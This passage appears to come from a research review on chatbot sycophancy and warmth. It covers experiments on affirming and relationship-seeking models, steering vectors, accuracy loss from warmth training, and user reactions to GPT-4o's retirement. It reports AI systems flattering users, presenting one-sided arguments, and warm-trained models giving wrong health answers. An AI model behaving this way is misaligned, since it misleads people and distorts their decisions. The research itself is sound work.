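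The ordinary chatbot lowered the answers of those leaning high by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the answers of those leaning low by 0.103. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.033, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected a chatbot to push the two groups further apart. The ordinary chatbot seems to have supported people's views but also raised enough points they hadn't considered to change some of their minds. A smaller gap isn't always better, but in tasks with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The more sycophantic one seemed to reduce errors less and to make people more certain of their answers.

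After each conversation, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5. They also said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. One of these choices would take effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so people had a small incentive to answer honestly. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of using the newer model |
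|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Choosing the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

Extra sycophancy made the chatbot slightly less popular, although the evidence for an effect on people's choices was weak. A better underlying model made a larger difference. If developers want people to come back, improving the model may work better than making it more flattering, at least for tasks like these.

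These results don't show that people would prefer a less sycophantic chatbot than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain did test that, and their version that put accuracy before agreement was less popular. People who discussed policy with it rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the one without instructions.

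| Study | Less affirming version | More affirming version | Which people rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's actions | Endorses them | More affirming |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral | Supports the user's views | More affirming |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy before agreement | Ordinary | More affirming |
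| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Sycophantic | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | More sycophantic | Less affirming, by a little |

The pattern suggests that people's approval rises as a model becomes more affirming, but only up to about the level of an ordinary commercial model. Developers may already have found that level by training on approval. But the tasks also differed, and people probably need less to feel understood when they estimate a tax bill than when they describe a quarrel with a sister. Researchers could test the pattern by trying several levels of affirmation on the same task.

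### Did the criticism improve the writing?

In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, emails improved by 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale after feedback from the accuracy-first version, 0.29 after feedback from the ordinary one and 0.24 after feedback from the most sycophantic. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The accuracy-first version prompted people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but the extra words didn't detectably improve the emails.

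This result supports flattery less than it seems to. The researchers told every version of the model to give feedback on the writing, so even the most sycophantic one could suggest improvements. The emails were also simple, and the instructions listed the points to cover, so criticism had less room to help than it would with a grant letter that left out the budget. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't assume a blunt model is more useful just because users like it less.

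### Praise and one-sided arguments

Sycophancy combines several behaviours that may affect people differently. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, whereas people enjoyed the chatbots mainly because of the validation. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that, across their tasks, the share of arguments supporting a person's leaning predicted the effect on decisions better than flattering language did.

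If both are right, a developer could keep deserved praise and add the arguments on the other side, avoiding some of the harm without losing all of the appeal. To test this, researchers would need to vary praise and one-sidedness independently.

People also seem to react differently to flattery when someone else receives it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read conversations between a chatbot and another person. Their ratings separated sycophancy into three parts, each related differently to trust.

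| Part of sycophancy | Example of what readers rated | Correlation with trust in two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 |

Readers who thought the chatbot more obsequious also thought it less useful. This could be partly because people who already disliked it were quicker to call its praise "excessive". Someone reading praise for a stranger's letter also has no reason to want it to be true, but the letter's writer does, so a developer who hires people to judge transcripts may underestimate how much users enjoy the same praise.

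### Lower ratings with the same influence

Users might discount what a model tells them if they know it is sycophantic. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with the same affirming model. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong.

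The warning reduced trust in the model's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and how likely people said they were to return by 0.15. But they felt just as understood, and their belief that they had behaved rightly fell by only 0.08, which could be due to chance. The data don't rule out a fall of up to 0.19, so the warning may have helped a little. Even so, a developer who saw approval fall after adding such a banner couldn't conclude that the model now had less influence on people's judgement.

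Cheng and colleagues found a similar separation between ratings and influence when they told some people that a human had written a reply and others that an AI had. People rated the reply more highly when told a human wrote it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the reply influenced their judgement. Ratings measure what people think of a source, but a source they rate poorly can still influence them.

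### Small effects and artificial flattery

Many of these effects are small. Social satisfaction differed by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. The trial lasted only three weeks, so we don't know whether the effect would change with longer use.

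The effects on ratings are mostly small too, but training can amplify even a modest preference for agreement, like the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.

A more serious objection is that researchers told their models to be sycophantic, perhaps more so than any product people use. This is true of Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot, which was more one-sided than all 54 other models they tested. But their ordinary chatbot was typical of those models, and Cheng and colleagues checked that their affirming model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

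Ordinary models can also respond strongly to what users want to hear. In Naveed and Fain's feedback test, a remark that the user really liked the work made the ordinary version's feedback more positive 95% of the time, excluding ties. For the accuracy-first version, the figure was 65%. A figure of 50% would mean the remark made no difference.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found that a model could mislead people even without being told to flatter them. They gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle in which players try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. In the original, players learn that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule. Many guess that each number must be two more than the last, but the rule is only that the numbers must increase.

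A player may guess that the numbers must go up in twos when the hidden rule allows any increasing sequence. If a chatbot then offers 10, 12, 14 as another example, it fits both rules, but the player may take it as support for the guess. Suppose one in ten increasing sequences goes up in twos. A player who thinks the chatbot picked the example at random from those that fit the hidden rule will consider it ten times as likely if the guess is right. But if the chatbot chose the example to match the guess, it provides no new evidence. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary model increased people's confidence and hindered discovery about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who got unbiased examples found the rule five times as often.

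The artificial instructions are therefore a weaker objection than they seem. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, though, so a developer would need to repeat them with its current model. The choice of topics may limit the results more. The three-week trial deliberately used situations in which agreement could be unwise, so its sycophantic version had more chances to do harm than it would in a typical week of use.

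### The value of feeling understood

People in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic version. A developer shouldn't dismiss this benefit because it came from a machine, since someone who feels understood after a bad day has gained something even if they learned nothing. People in the first experiment said they wanted emotional support more from friends than from an AI, but this is weak evidence against the benefit. They were rating what they expected to want, and some may never have tried getting such support from an AI.

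The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted, though. In human relationships, people who feel understood also tend to feel closer to others and be more open to their views. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic version didn't make people feel more understood by others or more aware that they might be wrong, and their emotional well-being was no better than that of people who used the neutral or challenging version. A pleasant conversation can still be worth having even if a survey weeks later shows no effect, but that is a reason to comfort people who want comfort, not to affirm everyone who asks for advice.

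Someone deciding whether to end a friendship may want to feel better and also to know whether the decision is right. A model that supports whatever they are leaning towards can make them feel better, but its support is no evidence that the decision is right, because it would have supported the opposite decision too. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic version's advice was also more focused on the user and less considerate of other people.

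People may feel understood even when a model doesn't agree with them. A model could describe the user's side accurately, acknowledge that the friend's behaviour hurt, and still suggest talking to the friend first. If people felt nearly as understood by that reply as by one that agreed with them, a developer could keep most of the comfort and drop the false reassurance. If they didn't, the developer would have to decide how much comfort to give up for better advice.

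## Experiments that vary warmth

To make people feel understood without agreeing with them, a reply would have to rely partly on its manner. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style didn't change how people judged their own part in a quarrel, but their participants read only one reply. Users talk to a model for months, so a developer also needs to know whether they still like its manner after that time and what else it affects.

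*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* followed people for four weeks. It varied relationship-seeking, a broader trait than warmth. The most relationship-seeking version of the AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences no program could have had and took a personal interest in the user. The least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

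### Turning a manner up and down

While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and its later stages turn those numbers into words. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers partway through. Adding it pushes the reply towards a trait, and subtracting it pushes the reply away:

new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

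Here λ is the dose. If the model's activity consisted of two numbers, 2 and 5, and the vector were 0.4 and −0.2, a dose of 0.5 would change the activity to 2.2 and 4.9. A dose of −1 would change it to 1.6 and 5.2. The real lists contain thousands of numbers.

To find the vector, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The researchers applied the vector to a version of Llama.

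Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

The vector's one serious side effect was to make the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of 1.5, though the trials used a somewhat narrower range of doses. If people preferred a higher dose, it may have been partly because the model agreed with them more.

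In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. People talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and half discussed government policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey roughly a month later.

### The first day and the twentieth

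After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (those with a positive dose) scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen to 4 points.

Engagingness ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19. The gap therefore narrowed by 0.36 points a session, or about 7 points between the first session and the twentieth. At that rate it would disappear after about 12 more sessions, but the change may well level off before then.

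A one-day test of the models would have got the direction right but overstated the later lead nearly threefold. Preference fine-tuning relies on similarly short-term judgements, so it fully rewards the first impression a warm manner makes without accounting for whether its appeal lasts.

People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. The difference averaged 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and it stayed about the same all month. People in the three-week sycophancy trial did rate the affirming version as more helpful, so people don't seem to mistake every pleasant manner for usefulness.

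People liked the model best at a warmth dose of 0.5, and a dose of 1 put some of them off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like the steered model at a dose of about 0.3, close to the most popular setting. Training on approval could have produced this level of warmth, though the trial didn't test that.

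### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette they hardly enjoy. Ratings of a chatbot mostly measure liking, while return visits come closer to measuring wanting.

The researchers measured wanting mainly by "separation distress", which is how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher. Distress rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster in the relationship-seeking groups. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the model.

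At the end, users of the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

Sadness is an imperfect measure of how much people want an AI. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model and also to finish a study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. The researchers therefore also tested whether people would give up time for the AI. They said they would shut down the servers, and let each person either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once for the same pay. 44% stayed to say goodbye.

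People said goodbye most often at moderate doses, but also fairly often to the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ overall. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. We can't conclude much from that figure alone, because wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show this pattern.

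Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or one more person in every 23. The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed policy with a colder one.

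Talking to relationship-seeking versions of the AI for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and connection to others). These versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder versions did, but this benefit shrank over the month. The topic seemed to matter slightly more than the AI's manner. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same, but the researchers didn't randomise people between the two trials.

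### Familiarity or fading novelty

If familiarity alone decided how much people liked a model, as the mere-exposure effect might suggest, ratings should have risen for every version. They rose only for the colder ones. Familiarity may still have helped the warmer versions, if the loss of novelty hurt them more:

change per session = gain from familiarity − loss of novelty

The ratings fit two explanations. Familiarity may have raised ratings of every version by 0.20 points a session, while fading novelty lowered ratings of the warm versions by 0.37 and of the cold ones, which had little novelty to lose, by only 0.01. Together these effects would produce the observed changes of −0.17 and +0.19. Alternatively, familiarity may have added nothing, and users of a cold version may have taken its brevity for rudeness on the first day and learned by the second week that it was just brief.

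Each person also used only one version, so their standards could have drifted without them noticing. The single-session group doesn't provide a check on this, because its members didn't talk to the model again before the final survey.

A small addition to the trial would have separated some of these explanations. After four weeks, the researchers could have given people an unfamiliar model with the same manner. Ratings that returned to first-day levels would have meant people had tired of the particular model, and ratings that stayed low would have meant they had tired of the manner. Letting everyone also try the opposite manner would have shown whether they had come to prefer what they were used to.

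Whatever the cause, users at first judged the colder versions too harshly, by roughly 3.6 points over the 20 sessions. A developer who replaces a warm model with a brisker one should therefore be wary of judging the new model by the first week's ratings. Ratings might recover by a different amount among users who had grown attached to the old model, as some had to GPT-4o.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

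People often soften bad news to protect a relationship. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether language models do the same when developers make them friendlier. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

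The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the questions. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the increase varied with what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
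| A wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and most models answer correctly, but the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026) quotes a warm model's answer that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Someone who is sad, mistaken and asking about their health is likely to get the worst answers. Standard tests contain few such messages, and nearly all the warm models did as well as the originals on ordinary tests of knowledge and mathematics.

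Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, also reduced accuracy, but by less and not in every case.

The results don't show that friendliness alone caused the damage, because the warm rewriting added validating language as well as empathy and informal language. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may also affirm their factual claims, in which case part of what the researchers varied was already close to sycophancy.

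Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, make a different objection. They trained each of three small models twice on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Both papers tested factual accuracy with the same three sets of questions, on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the three sets.

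| Model | Loss with original replies, in percentage points | Loss with warm replies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.0 | 5.3 |

The models lost accuracy even when nobody had made the replies warmer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the questions in the tests.

Their control is good, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. They used nearly ten times as many conversations, which gave the models more chance to drift. All three models were small, and in the earlier paper only the smallest model lost general knowledge. Two of the three test sets in their table were multiple-choice, and a model has less opportunity to soften the truth when it only has to pick an option. If warmth did no harm, the cold-trained models remain hard to explain, since they learned from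 the same conversations and were larger.

### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. With warm replies throughout, every model lost an average of 1 point or less on the same three question sets. Some of that success may be specific to the tests, because the examples came from the same collections as the questions.

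Honesty was harder to preserve. After the warm training, the three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Another version of each model learned to match its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. For all three models, this version was more honest than the uniformly warm one, though the test had only 125 questions. Resistance to sycophancy barely improved. Llama resisted it in 4% of cases before training and in 10% after learning to vary its tone.

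The link between manner and sycophancy also differs between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models. Agreeable personas made some models, including a Llama and a Qwen, much more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. This suggests the trade-off isn't inevitable. None of these three papers tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on its own model and include sad and mistaken users in the tests.

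### How much personality people want

People in the steering-vector trial liked a moderate dose best, and a shorter experiment at Northeastern University found something similar. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) gave 150 people up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with a chatbot that expressed a low, medium or high level of personality.

*People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits*, from Northeastern Global News, includes sample replies to a question about culture in Manhattan. All three versions suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low version did so in two short sentences, while the high version called Manhattan "a cultural playground" and added "How exciting!"

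The medium version beat the low one on all six measures, including trust, enjoyment and likeability, but clearly beat the high one only on likeability and perceived intelligence. The researchers raised or lowered five traits together, including conscientiousness and emotional stability, so people may have marked down the low version for seeming careless or irritable as well as less friendly.

Rahman and Desai also found that people gave higher ratings to a chatbot whose personality resembled their own. They scored the resemblance like this:

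similarity = 1 − (distance between the two personalities ÷ √80)

Each personality is a set of five trait scores from 1 to 5, so the largest possible distance between two personalities is √80. The low, medium and high versions score 1, 3 and 5 on every trait. A person who scores 3.5 on every trait is √(5 × 0.5²), or 1.12, from the medium version, which gives a similarity of 1 − 1.12/√80, or 0.87. Their similarity is 0.62 to the high version and 0.37 to the low one. Anyone near the middle of the scales therefore resembles the medium version most, and it is hard to tell whether such people like it because it is similar to them or because it is moderate. Comparing people who used the same version would help separate these explanations.

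The two teams seem to disagree about where current models stand. Northeastern Global News reports that the researchers found popular chatbots default to high expression, while the steering-vector team placed the typical 2025 model near the best-liked dose. The teams measured different traits in different ways, so a developer shouldn't adopt a target from either.

### Whether the best level depends on the task

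In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let people set the level of warmth themselves. Sixty people talked to a chatbot about an approaching deadline, a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team they had to lead. Before each conversation they set eight sliders, including Engagement, Decency and Serviceability, and after each reply they could move one.

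People ended up wanting high serviceability, which is roughly readiness to help, for all three tasks, but their other choices varied. For the nightmare, most people also wanted the chatbot to be engaging, thoughtful and decent. Choices varied most for the team problem, with six personality types at the start and five at the end, although 58% of people finished with a steady helper that put less emphasis on engagement. For the deadline, 47% settled on a lively, supportive partner and 38% on a plain assistant that was high only in serviceability.

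The split over the deadline is understandable, because someone in that position may want sympathy or a plan. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues call this their informational task, but the scenario described a person anxious and losing sleep. None of the tasks was as impersonal as fixing a spreadsheet formula, so the study probably understates how much people's preferences vary.

People also changed their minds once they saw the replies. For the nightmare, 81% began with a similar supportive personality, and more than two thirds of them moved to one that the researchers described as more capable. Trust was 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale afterwards, but the researchers compared trust in this chatbot with people's earlier trust in AI generally. They also had no group that used a fixed personality, so they can't tell whether the sliders caused the difference.

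A model's performance can also depend on whether its tone suits the task. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4o mini to be warm everywhere cut its score on general-knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided that loss.

### Disclosure, persistence and learning

The best argument for warmth is that it helps people do things they would otherwise avoid. Someone who feels at ease might mention that they have stopped taking a medicine, and the model can then give better advice. In the steering-vector trial, users of the relationship-seeking versions rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts only 2.5 points higher out of 100. The average across all versions was 68, so most of that comfort didn't depend on a relationship-seeking manner. The researchers didn't report whether people actually revealed more. Disclosure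 also carries a risk if the company stores what people say.

Warmth might also keep people working at something difficult. The trial offers little support for this, since people with a colder version were no more likely to drop out. But everyone was paid to take part, so the result may not apply to unpaid users, such as a student stuck on fractions at home who can close the app.

None of these experiments measured learning. To measure it, researchers could give students either a warm tutor or a brisk one with the same explanations and corrections, let them stop whenever they liked, and test them some weeks later without any AI. If the warm tutor's students practised for longer and did better on the test, warmth would have helped them, even if both groups rated their tutors equally.

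## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and blind comparisons with its successor

People in the month-long warmth trial knew they would lose their model at the end. ChatGPT's users had no warning on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o the same day. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. (An update to the same model, in April 2025, was the one OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.)

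After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days for paying customers, who had to select it. Six months later, OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it in ChatGPT, and paying customers get it back within days |
| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that the service may switch models when a conversation turns emotional, whichever one the user chose |
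| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the final retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

Business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers can still use older versions through OpenAI's API, which connects a model to other software.

### Why a loss can be informative

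Before August 2025, few users had reason to say, in a survey about which traits a model should have, that the next model should behave like the current one, because people seldom ask for what they already have. Once GPT-4o was gone, users could compare it with GPT-5 and say what was missing.

When it announced the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said the first removal had taught it more about how people used the model day to day. Some paying customers had needed time to move creative work elsewhere, and they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. OpenAI presumably already had logs of those conversations, but usage logs don't show what people would miss about a model.

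Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people had lost a working routine, while others felt a personal loss. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Willison (2025) made a similar point about people who relied on the model for life advice.

But removing a model takes away several things at once. Suppose the pottery teacher has used GPT-4o for a year to write her class newsletter, and then GPT-5 answers her usual request with a brisk list. She may miss the old model's jokes, her knack for getting a good draft out of it, or having a say in which model she used. A demand to "bring back 4o" could come from any of these losses. People also tend to value a thing more when they are losing it than when they are deciding whether to get it, which economists call the endowment effect, so the old model may have been better for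 her by less than her anger suggests.

### What people said they missed

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% showed relational attachment, such as treating the model as a friend, and 13% showed practical dependence, such as building work around it.

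About 6% of posts showed both themes. If the two were unrelated, about 3.5% would (0.27 × 0.13), so people who depended on the model for work also seem to have been more likely to feel attached to it. But longer posts have more room for both themes, which could explain some of the overlap.

The posts show why the two are hard to separate. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called it a partner. Another, who didn't care whether the new model was smarter, said that "a lot of smart people are assholes". Others had named the model and didn't believe it could survive the change. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

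The 27% is the share of posts that showed relational attachment, not the share of users or protesters who felt it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and 59% of the posts contained none of the ten themes. About two thirds of the rest showed relational attachment.

Lai also found that some of the anger was about losing the choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Posts with these words didn't express noticeably more grief. The sample is very small, and calling a change "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights. Still, a developer who counted every protest as support for GPT-4o's character would include some people who mainly objected to how OpenAI had treated them.

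Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts published in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, classified the posts. About 40% of the posts it could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and it labeled each of these with up to two kinds of reason.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
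|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Of the posts that mentioned style or quality, 89% also included another reason, most often trust or the relationship with the model. Long-time users apparently didn't think of the model's tone as a feature that another model could copy. Their statements are therefore hard to turn into instructions for a successor, because a new model can use the same jokes but has no history with the user.

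The sorting is provisional. One person and five AI models independently re-sorted 200 posts, and their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 across the six reasons in the table. This agreement is high enough to trust the overall pattern, but not to conclude that style mattered more than rights.

Wu's timeline also suggests that users objected to more than the lack of warning in August. They had about two weeks' notice of the February retirement, and OpenAI had by then released models adjusted in response to their complaints, but posting still peaked higher than in August. However, the protesters were better organised by February and may have expected this removal to be permanent, so comparing the two peaks doesn't isolate the effect of advance notice.

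Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours, nearly all from X. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the difference to Japanese culture placing more weight on relationships.

That may be right, but the study can't rule out simpler explanations. English speakers posted more memes and in-jokes, which are hard to classify and could hide attachment. Naito and an AI model sorted the posts separately, and the paper reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82. But they disagreed on 18% of posts, so 0.82 must be the uncorrected figure, and the corrected one is probably nearer 0.7. Errors at that rate wouldn't eliminate a gap of 40 percentage points. A developer who read only English posts could have seriously underestimated how attached Japanese users sounded.

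### A self-selected minority

People who were indifferent to GPT-4o, or glad to see it go, had little reason to use the protest hashtag #keep4o. The studies also count posts rather than people, and the accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.1% would be 700,000 people, over a hundred times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. The protesters were therefore probably a small minority even of the people who still used the model.

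The 0.1% figure doesn't show how many people preferred GPT-4o, either. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, petitioners objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so they had to switch back manually, and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. Most people keep the default, so the number who switched back is closer to a minimum for how many preferred GPT-4o. The outlet also reports that an older petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, eight months after the retirement.

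How strongly people protest is also a poor guide to how good a model was. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that, in online communities of people with AI companions, intense grief went together with a strong tendency to see the chatbot as human. Two users who lost equally useful replies could therefore grieve very differently. A developer has good reason to respond with care to the user who grieves more, but not to infer that this user's replies were better.

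### Testing the claim of lost empathy

Many protesters said the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same emotional conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, with ten messages in each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree's growing dependence on a chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

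| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores differed by a tenth of a point, which could be due to chance (p = 0.115). In the eight mental-health conversations, the difference was small but statistically detectable, and GPT-4o scored lowest.

The other two differences are clearer. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that the judge thought should come from a professional, and in the conversation about panic attacks it scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. So even if users were right to find GPT-4o more comforting, it was sometimes worse at noticing that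 they were in danger.

The empathy result is much weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of replies, because Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to "be warm", which could have removed the difference users were complaining about. A model that is warm only when asked would pass this test and still disappoint ChatGPT users who don't give it that instruction.

Keeman and Keeman also didn't test the models that most protesters were comparing. They tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, whereas paying customers had moved from GPT-4o to the full GPT-5 and later to GPT-5.2. The GPT-4o they tested may not have been the version people missed either. They don't specify which version they used, and Wu points out that OpenAI never released a dated API version matching the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

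EmpathyC, a tool from the company Michael Keeman founded, scored the replies, and nobody has yet validated its scores against those of human experts. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to distinguish good replies from outstanding ones. The scripted users also couldn't react to the replies, so the test couldn't measure whether one model was better at drawing people out.

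### Were users wrong about what they had lost?

Users could have noticed a real change but been wrong to call it empathy. In the lens model, "empathetic" describes an impression, which users might form from cues such as emojis, jokes or paragraphs instead of bullet points. EmpathyC measures whether replies recognise and validate a feeling, which a reply can do even in a bulleted list.

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive, with fewer emojis and less sycophancy, and promised a warmer version after users complained. A user who said "it has lost its empathy" may therefore have noticed a real change in tone and used "empathy" as the closest word for it. A user who missed the flattery might have used the same word.

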